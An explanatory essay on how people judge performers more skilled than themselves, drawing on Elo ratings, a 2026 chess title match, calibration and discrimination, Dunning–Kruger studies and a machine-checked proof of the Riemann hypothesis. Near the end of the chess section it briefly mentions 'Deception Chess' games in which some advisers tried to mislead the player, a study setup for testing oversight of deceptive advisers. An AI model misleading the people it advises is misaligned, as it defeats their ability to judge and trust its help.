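# Judging performance above one's own level, and how skill ratings are built and tested

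## What would it mean to judge someone better than yourself correctly?

People often have to assess work that they could not do themselves. A patient chooses a surgeon, a manager reviews an engineer's design, and someone with no legal training decides whether to rely on an AI system's legal advice. In each case, the judge is less skilled at the task than the performer. Psychologists have studied how accurate such judgements are. Statisticians and sports bodies have instead built rating systems that estimate skill from the results of contests. The best known is the Elo rating in chess, a number that changes after each game. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them.

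Suppose a member of a local chess club is following the world championship match that began in Geneva in November 2026, and has to say who is stronger, the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, or the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov. Both are grandmasters, and either would beat the club member almost every time.

### Three tasks inside one judgement

The club player might look for errors. After four draws, Gukesh offered a queen trade in the fifth game, which ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) describes as the first major mistake of the match. The trade led to a lost endgame, and Sindarov won. The chess writer Shahade (2026), in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake*, notes that players at every level trade pieces too readily under pressure, so a club player may well recognise the type of mistake. Seeing why this trade lost is harder, because it depended on a sequence several moves long, which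 Gukesh told reporters he had missed.

Other errors are even harder to see. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), Gukesh had one chance of a large advantage in the tenth game, and it required advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. The move captured nothing and gave no check. Players easily overlook quiet moves, as Shahade remarks of another game in the match, because they train so intensively to look for checks and captures.

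Judging two stronger players can mean ranking them, finding their errors, or estimating how good each is in absolute terms. A judge can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others.

An obvious error may reveal little about a player's strength. In 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played a match against the computer program Deep Fritz. ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) reports that he played a profound game, pushed the program to the edge of defeat, and then overlooked that it could checkmate him on the next move. Shahade's *Kramnik Misses Mate in One* (2006) called the mate "unbelievably simple". Any club player could have pointed out the error, but one who concluded from it that Kramnik was weaker than another grandmaster who made no blunders that day would have ranked them wrongly. Conversely, someone who cannot follow a single move may still identify the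 stronger player from the scoreboard.

A judge can also rank two players correctly but get their levels wrong, or the reverse. When Gukesh and Sindarov met at a tournament in January 2026, their Elo ratings were 2754 and 2726, according to Plysight's *Sindarov v Gukesh, by the numbers* (2026), a statistical preview of the match. A judge who guessed 2740 for both would have been 14 points out on each but would not have identified the higher-rated player. A judge who guessed 2500 for Gukesh and 2450 for Sindarov would have had the order right but both levels wrong by more than 250 points, which is wider than a whole class of players on Elo's scale.

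Researchers on teaching call these two kinds of success relative and absolute accuracy. Relative accuracy is how closely a teacher's ranking of the pupils matches their ranking on a test. Absolute accuracy is how closely the level the teacher assigns matches the level the test finds. Hosoya, Blömeke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*, trace the idea that accuracy has several components to the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Teachers need absolute accuracy to set the pace for a whole group, and relative accuracy to give each child suitable work within it. Similarly, a patient choosing between two surgeons only needs to rank them, but deciding whether to have a risky operation at all requires some idea of how good the better surgeon is.

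In chess, even an "absolute" level is a position relative to other players, unlike a runner's time, which a stopwatch can measure. The physicist Arpad Elo, who designed the rating system, distinguished ordinal scales, which give only an order, from interval scales, which also give the size of the gaps. His ratings form an interval scale, but as he explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), the numbers are arbitrary and only the differences between them have meaning. A judge who wants to estimate a player's level therefore has to know something about the wider population of players.

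### Skill and performance

All three tasks are harder because players do not always play equally well, so it matters whether the judge is assessing a skill or a performance. Skill is a lasting capacity. A performance is one sample of what that capacity produces, and it also depends on sleep, nerves, the opponent's preparation and luck. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) makes a similar distinction in education, noting that instructors can observe only performance during training, which is often an unreliable guide to whether students have learned anything lasting.

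Elo built his system on the same idea. He assumed that a player's performance varies around an average level, and that large departures from it are rarer than small ones. He wrote that the poorest player in a class will, on a good day, play about as well as the best on an off day. A judge who watched only a game between them on those days and called them equally strong would be wrong, even though they played about equally well. Flying Colours Maths' *Dictionary of Mathematical Eponymy* quotes Elo's 1962 comparison of rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind.

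Better judgement cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose a judge can always tell which of two players played better on a given day, and the stronger player plays better on 60 per cent of days. After watching one game, the judge will name the stronger player 60 per cent of the time. If the judge watches eleven games and names whoever played better in most of them, this rises to about 75 per cent, provided each day is independent of the others. With 101 games it reaches about 98 per cent.

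Plysight found only two classical (slow) games between Sindarov and Gukesh before Geneva. Sindarov won the first in 2022. In the second, in January 2026, Gukesh gave up his queen and held a winning position for 25 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Both players therefore received the same score, which doesn't reflect Gukesh's long advantage. Plysight concluded that two games were too few to show a pattern and turned to the players' records against other opponents.

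Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as requiring performance that is both superior and reproducible. They include reproducibility because luck affects almost every outcome, especially in small samples. One brilliant game or one successful operation is superior performance, but it doesn't show that the person can repeat it.

### Where ground truth comes from

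A judgement is correct if it agrees with the ground truth, a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge's opinion. Ground truth can come from several sources.

Results are the most familiar. The rules of chess determine who won, whatever anyone thinks of the play. But results depend on the opposition. Elo pointed out that a player's tournament total reflects only how that player did against the other people in that tournament.

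An answer key can settle the quality of a single piece of work. A sum is right or wrong, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm that Kramnik's king had no escape. For subtler moves, the closest substitute for a key is a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. Plysight had an engine check every move in 71 of Sindarov's games and 79 of Gukesh's. In most positions an engine gives a very good estimate rather than a proof, but the estimate doesn't depend on what the club player thinks. However, it can leave out something that people value. In the sixth game of the match, Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, and Shahade admired the move precisely because it was not clearly winning and set his opponent difficult problems. A key that recorded only whether a move wins against best play would not include how difficult the move was to answer.

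When there is no contest or answer key, later outcomes may provide a way to check a judgment, such as whether a patient recovers or a forecast event happens. These outcomes can take years to arrive, and they depend on much besides the performer. For example, a surgeon who accepts the hardest cases may lose more patients than a weaker colleague who turns them away.

Expert consensus is the weakest of the four. It doesn't depend on the judge's own opinion, but it still depends on other people's. Experts who trained in the same tradition can share the same mistake. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. Ten such astrologers might agree closely, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. Consensus also brings back the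 original difficulty, since somebody has to decide who the experts are.

Many fields have little besides informed opinion to judge quality by. No objective measure settles how good a film review or a school essay is. Even chess once relied on informed opinion. According to Elo, the rating systems that came before his won acceptance because their lists generally agreed with the estimates of knowledgeable players.

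### Discrimination and calibration

When there is a ground truth, a judge can be wrong in two different ways. In this invented example, five students take a test that has an answer key, and two judges estimate each student's score without seeing the results.

| Student | Score on the test | Judge A's estimate | Judge B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 65 | 72 |
| Ben | 71 | 66 | 72 |
| Chloe | 72 | 67 | 72 |
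| Dev | 73 | 68 | 72 |
| Ella | 74 | 69 | 72 |

Judge A scores all five students five points too low but ranks them perfectly. Judge B's scores are closer, with an average error of 1.2 points and none above two, but Judge B cannot tell any of the students apart.

Discrimination is how well a judge's scores separate better performers from worse ones, whatever scale the judge uses. Judge A has perfect discrimination and Judge B has none. Calibration is how closely the judge's scores match the actual ones, and Judge B is much better calibrated than Judge A. Probabilities can also be well or badly calibrated. If a club player gives each of a hundred predictions a 70 per cent chance of being right, good calibration means that about seventy come true.

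Which fault matters more depends on the purpose. A school with one scholarship to award should ask Judge A, who will pick Ella. A school that wants to know whether the class as a whole has reached 70 should ask Judge B, since Judge A would report that every student had failed. Judge A's fault is also much easier to correct. Anyone who learns one or two students' true scores can see the shift and add five points to the rest, but can't work out the students' order from Judge B's five identical scores.

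A study that measures only one of these qualities therefore doesn't show whether a judge has the other. The correlation between Judge A's estimates and the test scores is 1, and it would still be 1 if Judge A had rated everyone forty points lower. *The effects of special educational needs and socioeconomic status*, a paper on how teachers and parents judge pupils' abilities, examines relative accuracy and acknowledges that it therefore cannot show how large the judges' errors are.

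In *The Level Above Mine*, the AI researcher and writer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed as a general rule that "you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own". He added that perhaps everyone more than about one standard deviation above the judge starts to blur together, though he called that figure a wild guess. (A standard deviation measures how widely a group is spread around its average.) His conjecture is about discrimination, and it describes a club player who, like Judge B, rightly places both grandmasters far above the club but sees no difference between them. A club player who underrated all grandmasters by the same amount would have a milder problem and could still pick the winner.

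### Judging the work and counting results

A judge can find out who is better by examining the work, as the club player does when following the moves, or by ignoring the moves and counting results.

Counting takes very little skill. Plysight compared how Sindarov and Gukesh had each scored, over about a year, against other opponents rated close to his rival. Sindarov took 58 per cent of the points from 38 games, and Gukesh took 40 per cent from 42. A lay judge, someone with no training in the skill, can see which number is larger without knowing the rules of chess.

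Someone who judges players by counting their results still has to decide which results to count. Gukesh held the title going into the match, and Sindarov was only fourth in the world rankings. But ChessBase's *Javokhir Sindarov* (2026) reported that Sindarov's results over the previous twelve months were better than any other player's, and that he had gained 61 Elo points in a year while Gukesh lost 53. The title, the rankings and the recent results are all based on games won or lost, but they cover different periods and don't all indicate that the same player is stronger.

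Counting also requires many games. Elo regarded performance in a single game as an abstraction that nobody can measure objectively. At best, he thought, a panel of experts might crudely score each move, as judges do in boxing and gymnastics. Over many games, performance can be measured from a player's percentage score and the strength of the opposition. But we can't tell from this measurement why a player did well or whether a particular move was sound. Similarly, a patient can only partly judge from a doctor's overall record whether a particular diagnosis is right.

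A judge who is good enough to see what matters can assess a performance by examining the work itself, even from a single case and without a contest. Chess players now combine this kind of examination with contest results. Hardly anyone can check for themselves why an engine ranks one quiet pawn move above another, but players accept its evaluation because engines have beaten the best human players for years, and anyone can count those wins.

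## Is judging a performance easier than producing it?

Where there are no results to count, a judge has to look at the work itself. A well-known argument in psychology implies that this is as hard as doing the work. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, a review of research on why people fail to notice their own ignorance, holds that evaluating an answer, whether one's own or someone else's, draws on the same expertise as choosing the right answer in the first place. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

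- Producing a right answer requires knowing what makes it right.
- Judging an answer requires that same knowledge.
- Therefore, someone who cannot produce the right answer cannot judge one either.

People can fail to produce an answer because they lack something other than knowledge, such as time, strength or a steady hand, and they may still be able to judge one. The argument that people can't judge what they can't produce works only if knowing what makes an answer right is also enough to produce it.

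### Where one skill does both jobs

In grammar, the knowledge needed to write a correct sentence is usually enough to judge one. In "The list of names are long," the verb should be "is" because it goes with "list". Writers who know this will get the verb right and notice when others don't, while writers who think it goes with "names" will make the mistake and miss it in other people's work. Logic, Dunning's other example, is similar. Someone who believes that a wet street proves it has rained will argue that way and accept the same argument from others. Kruger and Dunning used both skills in the 1999 experiments that gave the Dunning-Kruger effect its name.

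Dunning also describes a study of first-year nursing students, who dressed a wound and then, with an instructor, watched a video of themselves doing it. The students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92 per cent of the errors with gloves, but only 15 per cent of those with swabs and 24 per cent of those with cleaning solutions. They seem to have been unable to see the errors they had not yet learned to avoid. Some may also have been reluctant to find fault with themselves, but that alone would not explain why they noticed nearly all the glove errors and missed most of the others.

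### Where judging takes a different skill

Dunning himself limits the argument, because he thinks people judge better when judging and doing take different skills. Making a free throw in basketball takes coordination and technique, but anyone with adequate eyesight can see whether the ball went in. He cites a review in which the correlation between people's opinions of their own performance and their actual performance was about 0.47 for athletic tasks, 0.33 for skilled technical knowledge, 0.17 for medical tasks and 0.04 for managerial skills. This pattern fits his view, but these are self-assessments, and the measures of actual performance also differ in quality. A stopwatch measures a runner far more reliably than a supervisor's report measures a manager, and an unreliable measure lowers the correlation however well people judge.

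Some finished products are as easy to judge as a free throw, which anyone can see go in or miss. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and a tenant can tell that the roof leaks. But this works only for qualities people can perceive, so the same tenant can't tell whether the wiring behind the wall is safe.

A club player may not understand why a chess move is bad, but can see the result when a strong opponent exploits it. The judge doesn't need to have the relevant knowledge as long as someone else does. A statistical model in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* relies even more on outside knowledge. It relates players' moves to Elo ratings using the values that chess engines give to the available moves, and has no representation of the pieces or the board.

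### Finding an answer and checking one

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 could try the prime numbers in order, but would fail 23 times before reaching 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes only one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with larger numbers, because doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of divisions this search may need but only quadruples the work of long multiplication.

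Both people know that the answer is right if the factors multiply to 8,633, but one of them hasn't found those factors. Factoring therefore shows that knowing what makes an answer right is not always enough to produce it.

The same is true of word puzzles such as Boggle, in which players look for words by moving between neighbouring letters in a grid. Dunning reports that participants in one of his studies thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. After seeing the full list, they lowered their opinion of their ability. Evidently they could recognise many good answers that they had failed to find.

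Dunning's sample grid has the letters A to P in order, in four rows of four. Few people would find "plonk" in it, but anyone can trace the word from P up to L and then through O, N and K. A judge can confirm every word on a list this way, but checking that the list is complete is much harder. Dunning lists 15 English words in the grid and gives that as the total, but he leaves out "fab", which runs diagonally from F to A and then across to B. Similarly, a patient may be able to confirm that a treatment worked, but not that the doctor considered every better one.

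### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics now has an extreme example of the gap between finding a proof and checking one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and states that all the function's zeros, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones, lie on a single line.

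Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code contains no comments and that a prose version, which Alpöge chose not to publish, ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. So the premise that producing a right answer requires knowing what makes it right does not hold for him individually, although Claude may have supplied the knowledge he lacked.

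The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October to 16 November. Checking the proof was far quicker. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checking program accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. These times don't include compiling the code or exporting the proof to a file the checkers could read.

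The checking is this fast because it is mechanical. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of rules. This comparison requires no insight into prime numbers and doesn't depend on how the proof was found.

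The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared mathematics library.) The volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. A non-mathematician may therefore conclude, without following any of the argument, that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

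This conclusion still depends on trust, above all that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog about learning Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. The guide gives a Lean version that looks right and compiles, but it uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof and a careless reader would think it proved the intended theorem.

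Readers can also mistake what a piece of code is for. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts about 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is small. The formal statement is one line long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which experts have examined carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. Other theorems leave much more for people to check. Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and its statement of the theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial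 definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

The checking programs must also be sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. To guard against such bugs, the volunteers ran several independently written programs, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Breitner wrote the fastest checker that Sutherland used, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

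Finally, people who haven't run the checks must trust those who have. But dozens of people reported compiling the code successfully, and Sutherland published instructions for repeating the checks. Repeating them takes about 100 gigabytes of memory but no knowledge of number theory.

A lay judge learns nothing from this about why the hypothesis is true. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end. The checkers also could not rank two valid proofs by how illuminating they are, because both would pass.

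### How much a single move reveals

Most expert advice can't be checked like this. Suppose two advisers each recommend a chess move to a club player, who has to decide which adviser is stronger. The forum writer Muireall asked how much anyone could learn from such evidence. The answer depends on whether chess skill consists of a small advantage on every move or of getting a few decisive moves right.

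Muireall starts with whole games. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500. With a gap of 300 points, the stronger player scores about 85 per cent by the usual formula, which is enough to tell the two players apart reasonably well. The range holds nine such gaps, or about ten distinguishable levels.

Suppose a game consists of 30 equally important contests, one for each move, and whoever wins more of them wins the game. The stronger player's average advantage is 30 times as large over the game as on one move. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the typical size of luck grows only with the square root of the number of moves, to about 5.5 times its size on one move. The ratio of advantage to luck is therefore also about 5.5 times as large over the game. Ten levels divided by 5.5 is about 1.8, so on a single move the whole range from beginner to the best engine shrinks to fewer than two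 levels.

On this model, the stronger of two players one level apart wins only about 59 per cent of the single-move contests. Even a perfect judge of moves would therefore often pick the wrong player after seeing one move from each.

The figure of ten levels depends on the win rate used to separate one level from the next. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, another forum post, uses the example of each player beating the next 60 per cent of the time. By the usual formula, that takes a gap of only about 70 rating points, which would give chess nearly 40 levels. A single move would still be about 5.5 times less revealing than a game. The post also points out that a match of ten chess games has more levels than a single game, although it requires the same knowledge.

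Poker is closer to this model of small advantages. *Playing in the dark* estimates that a strong professional's edge over a merely competent player is about five per cent of the money wagered, and that luck outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. A judge who watched one hand would learn almost nothing about which player was better.

If chess skill instead consists of avoiding blunders, most moves don't distinguish two players, because both would choose equally good ones. On a rare decisive move, however, the difference between them can be nearly as clear as over a whole game. If one move in 30 is decisive, a judge who looks at a single random position has a 1 in 30 chance of seeing it. A judge who can recognise the critical position does far better, but recognising it may take skill. Gukesh's missed chance in the tenth game at Geneva, for example, was a quiet pawn move.

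Muireall thinks real chess is closer to this second model. His impression is that the worst move in a game explains the result better than the average quality of the moves, but he offers no data. Gukesh's queen trade in the fifth game fits the idea, though one game isn't enough to show which model is better.

Muireall also proposed an experiment to test how well a player can distinguish stronger advisers. The player would first play many games against other engines with advice from an engine of about the player's own strength, to establish a rating for the pair, and then repeat this with a series of stronger advisers. Next, the player would receive advice from two engines at once, without knowing which was which. In one version, the player would see only each engine's preferred moves and their scores. In another, the player could also explore the continuations each engine expected. In the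 most permissive version, the player could use the engines in any way, including playing them against each other.

The player's rating with both engines should fall between the ratings achieved with each one alone. If it is close to the rating with the better engine, the player can tell good advice from bad. If the player is only guessing, the expected rating depends on the model. If every move matters equally, guessing should give a rating about midway between the two. If blunders decide games, following the weaker engine half the time means playing enough of its blunders to lower the rating towards that engine's level.

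The experimenter could repeat this with different pairs to find out whether engines rated 2700 and 3300 are harder to tell apart than engines rated 1800 and 2100. The results might also show whether players favour the weaker adviser because its suggestions are closer to their own ideas. They would not be easy to interpret, though. Stronger players draw more often at the same rating gap, so a player who sees no difference between two very strong engines may be missing a real one, or there may be little difference to see. Weak engines also tend to make mistakes that a weak human would not.

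Muireall did not run the experiment and said he had little motivation to, because he doubted that any result would change minds about more important questions. Nobody appears to have published results from it since. The *Deception Chess* games also gave a player several advisers, but some tried to mislead the player.

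## Can people recognise performers who are better than they are?

Muireall's experiment would have tested whether a chess player can tell a stronger adviser from a weaker one. Psychologists have asked students to do something similar with tests that have an answer key. Justin Kruger and David Dunning did so first, in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the paper behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how well they did. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because judging an answer takes the same skill as producing one. If that is right, people who do badly should also be worse at recognising competence in others, and one of the paper's experiments tested this directly.

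### Grading other students' grammar

In the first phase of the experiment, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and the student either left that part alone or chose one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 who had scored in the top quarter, and all of them came. Each received five tests that other students had completed and estimated how many of the 20 answers on each were right. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and the researchers told the graders that the tests reflected the full range of scores.

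For each grader, Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the five estimates and the five true scores. It averaged 0.37 for the bottom-quarter students and 0.66 for the top-quarter students. They also added up the sizes of each grader's errors over the five tests, ignoring whether the estimates were too high or too low. This total averaged 17.4 marks for the bottom-quarter students and 9.2 for the top-quarter students.

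The weaker students could clearly recognise quality to some degree, because their correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. If they had marked at random, the average correlation for 17 graders would usually have fallen within about 0.12 of zero. If marks and scores both follow a bell curve, a grader with a correlation of 0.37 picks the better of two tests about 62 per cent of the time. For the stronger students, whose correlation was 0.66, the figure is about 73 per cent. On this measure, the weaker students beat chance by about as much as the stronger students beat them.

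The weaker students could tell the tests apart to some extent, but their marks were poorly calibrated. Their marks were further from the true scores than those of a grader who ignored the answers and gave every test the class average of 13.3. Judging by the gap between the two groups' own averages, 9.2 and 16.4, that grader would have been out by only about 11 marks in total.

The experiment only partly tested whether people can judge those better than themselves, because the five tests covered the whole range of scores. A student who had scored 9 was mostly grading better work than their own, while one who had scored 16 was mostly grading worse. The experiment doesn't show how well the top students would have judged tests by people well above them. The samples were also small, and the difference between the two correlations only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

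After the grading, the students rated themselves again. Those in the bottom quarter had originally placed their own test at the 61st percentile, meaning better than 61 per cent of the class, but they had beaten only about 10 per cent. Seeing five other tests moved their estimate to the 65th percentile, a change small enough to be chance. The top students raised theirs from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to the true figure of 89. Kruger and Dunning think the top students had assumed that most people would give the same correct answers as they did, until they saw the other tests. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) still says experts are modest because they overestimate how much their peers know.

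Most of the work the weaker students saw was better than their own, so they had the most to learn from the exercise, but they did not lower their opinion of themselves. Kruger and Dunning recall the psychologist Richard Nisbett's joke that you could measure people's intelligence by how quickly they realised that his colleague Amos Tversky was smarter than they were.

### A perfect score that looks average

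Dunning later studied how people judge top performers. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, an interview about his research, he described giving people a logic test and then showing them other students' completed tests, which ranged from terrible to perfect. They judged the worst tests accurately, estimating about 4 correct answers out of 20 when a student had 4, but they thought a student with all 20 right had only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference, so they were probably not just being careless. Dunning added that people agreed on who the poor performers were but not on who the top performers were.

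These figures come from an interview that doesn't give the number of participants or how widely their estimates varied. Dunning (2015) reviewed research on the problem in *On Identifying Human Capital* and concluded that most people fail to recognise genius in others. In 2019 he published another article on what he calls the "best option illusion" in judging oneself and others. However, *The Cassandra Quandary*, his paper specifically about failing to recognise superior skill in one's peers, was still listed as in preparation in his *Vita* of August 2025. The logic-test figures therefore deserve less weight than the grammar results, which have been open to criticism since 1999.

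Dunning has offered two explanations for why people underrate the best. One, which he gave in You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript*, a podcast interview, is that amateurs have rarely seen the top of their field and so don't know how far above them it is. The best swimmer at a school may turn out to be near the bottom of those trying out for a college team. The podcast's host and his friends, who played a fighting game among themselves, thought they were the best in the world at it until they invited champions from around the country and each lost both matches against them.

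That may well explain errors in judging open-ended skills such as swimming, but it can't explain the errors in the logic test, where the scale stopped at 20 and the judges had a perfect paper in front of them. Dunning told SmartPlanet that people who see a correct answer that differs from their own think it is wrong because they believe theirs is right.

### Marking by one's own answers

A simple model, which doesn't come from Dunning's data, illustrates how much this habit could distort a judge's marks. Suppose a judge marks each answer on a multiple-choice test as right if it matches the one the judge would have given. Let *q* be the share of questions the performer gets right, *p* the share the judge would get right, and *k* the number of options per question.

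The two answers can match in two ways. Both people may be right, which happens with probability *qp* if their successes are independent. Or both may be wrong and choose the same wrong option. If wrong answers fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong options, this has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). The share of answers the judge is expected to mark as right is therefore:

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1)

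Suppose a judge would get 65 per cent of the questions right on a test with five options per question. For a perfect performer, *q* is 1 and the second term is zero, which leaves 0.65, so the judge gives 13 marks out of 20. For a performer who gets 4 out of 20, *q* is 0.2 and the two terms are 0.13 and 0.07. They add up to 0.2, so the judge gives the correct mark of 4.

The table shows the expected marks from three judges of different ability.

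| Performer's true score | Mark from a judge who would score 9 | Mark from a judge who would score 13 | Mark from a judge who would score 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 7.75 | 10.75 | 13.75 |
| 20 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

Every judge gives the worst performer 4 out of 20, because random guesses among five options match anyone's answers one time in five. A perfect performer gets the score the judge would get on the test. So judges agree about the worst performer but disagree about the best, as Dunning reported. Paying the judges would not help, since they are already marking as honestly as they can. The model's close match to Dunning's figures is weak evidence, though, because it depends on assuming a judge who would score 13 and a test with five options per question, and other values would give different marks.

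On average the judges still put the performers in the right order, but they see much smaller gaps between them. The true scores run from 4 to 20, a gap of 16 marks. The judge who would score 13 themselves sees a gap of 9 marks, and the judge who would score 9 sees a gap of only 5.

A judge can rank a weaker performer above a stronger one if the weaker performer shares the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge has 13 answers right and 7 wrong. One performer gets all 20 right. Another gets 16 right and makes the same mistakes as the judge on the other four. The judge gives the first performer 13 and the second 17.

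Such overlaps are rare when mistakes are random, but some mistakes are very common. In Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, the transcript of a talk and conversation, Dunning describes asking Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the sun. They were about 80 per cent sure of their answers, but only 15 per cent correctly chose winter, fewer than if they had guessed at random. Most people think it is summer, so a typical judge would accept that answer and mark winter wrong.

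Asking more judges would not help with a question like this, because most would make the same mistake. Dunning warns that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead an organisation when too few people can identify the best idea. If the judges' mistakes were independent, averaging their marks would rank the performers correctly, but judges who would score 13 themselves would still give the perfect performer only 13.

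The model also assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread randomly across the test. In practice, some questions are harder than others, and weaker people tend to miss the hard ones. Suppose the judge knows the 13 easiest answers and misses the 7 hardest, and each performer also gets the easiest questions right and misses the rest. The judge then gives an expected mark of 9.75 to a performer who scores 8, and 14.75 to one who scores 13. Above a score of 13, the expected mark falls, because the extra right answers are all to questions that the judge gets wrong. A performer who scores 16 gets 14, and one who scores 20 gets 13.

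This judge can tell performers apart well up to the judge's own level. Performers above that level all look much the same to the judge, though the weaker ones look slightly better. Yudkowsky's conjecture that levels far above the judge blur together fits this version of the model but not the first, in which the judge sees the gap between 16 and 20 as clearly as the gap between 4 and 8.

Real judges don't follow either version strictly. The grammar test had five options per question, so the first version predicts that students who had scored 9.2 on average would give the average test about 7 marks instead of 13.3, and that their errors over five tests would total at least 31. The actual total was 17.4. For the top students, the same version predicts a total of about 10, close to the actual 9.2. The weaker students must have given credit for many answers that differed from their own. They may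 have recognised a better answer when they saw it, as the Boggle players did, or simply doubted their own.

Judges who accept answers they are unsure of make a different error, which is to overrate weak performers. Suppose a judge knows 13 of the 20 answers for certain and accepts whatever the performer says on the other seven. The perfect performer still gets 20, but the performer with 4 right answers gets about 9.6, because the judge misses many of the mistakes.

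People seem to accept many claims they can't check. In research by Patton and Dunning, which Dunning described as still under way, one group judges a set of scientific headlines and another group judges their opposites. For example, one headline says that pure alcohol has more calories than fat, and its opposite says that fat has more. Only one of each pair can be true, so the two groups should on average call about half of the statements true, but they call well over half true. People who know more science are somewhat better at spotting true statements, but their main advantage is in rejecting false ones.

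Whether judges already have an answer in mind may therefore affect which performers they misjudge. People who have just taken a logic test have their own answers, and they underrate the best performers. A patient hearing a diagnosis often has no answer in mind, and may be more likely to overrate a bad doctor than to underrate a good one.

### The statistical criticisms

Critics have raised many statistical objections to the Dunning–Kruger effect, most of them about how people judge themselves. In the original studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. The critics accept these figures but dispute the explanation for them.

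Their main objection is regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as skill, so the lowest scorers include some people who were unlucky. Even if everyone knew their own skill exactly, this group would on average rate themselves above their scores. The highest scorers include some people who were lucky, so as a group they would seem to underrate themselves. People who know little about their own ability also have good reason to guess that they are near the average, which has the same effect.

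Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and reproduced the familiar pattern. The bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile on average, and the top quarter at the 70th. The researchers then simulated people who placed themselves closer to the average than they were and also added six IQ points to their estimates. The simulated results almost exactly matched the real ones, even though the simulation did not assume that unskilled people especially lack insight. Greenberg and Cobeta think that Kruger and Dunning's explanation may still be true, but that the pattern can arise without it.

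The apparent size of students' errors in judging themselves also depends on whether the results are given in marks or percentiles. Fortune (2023) points out that on the original logic test the bottom quarter got about 10 questions out of 20 right and the top quarter about 17, while both groups estimated about 14. In marks, the bottom quarter's overestimate was only slightly larger than the top quarter's underestimate. It looks far larger in percentiles, because the bottom quarter thought they had beaten 62 per cent of the others.

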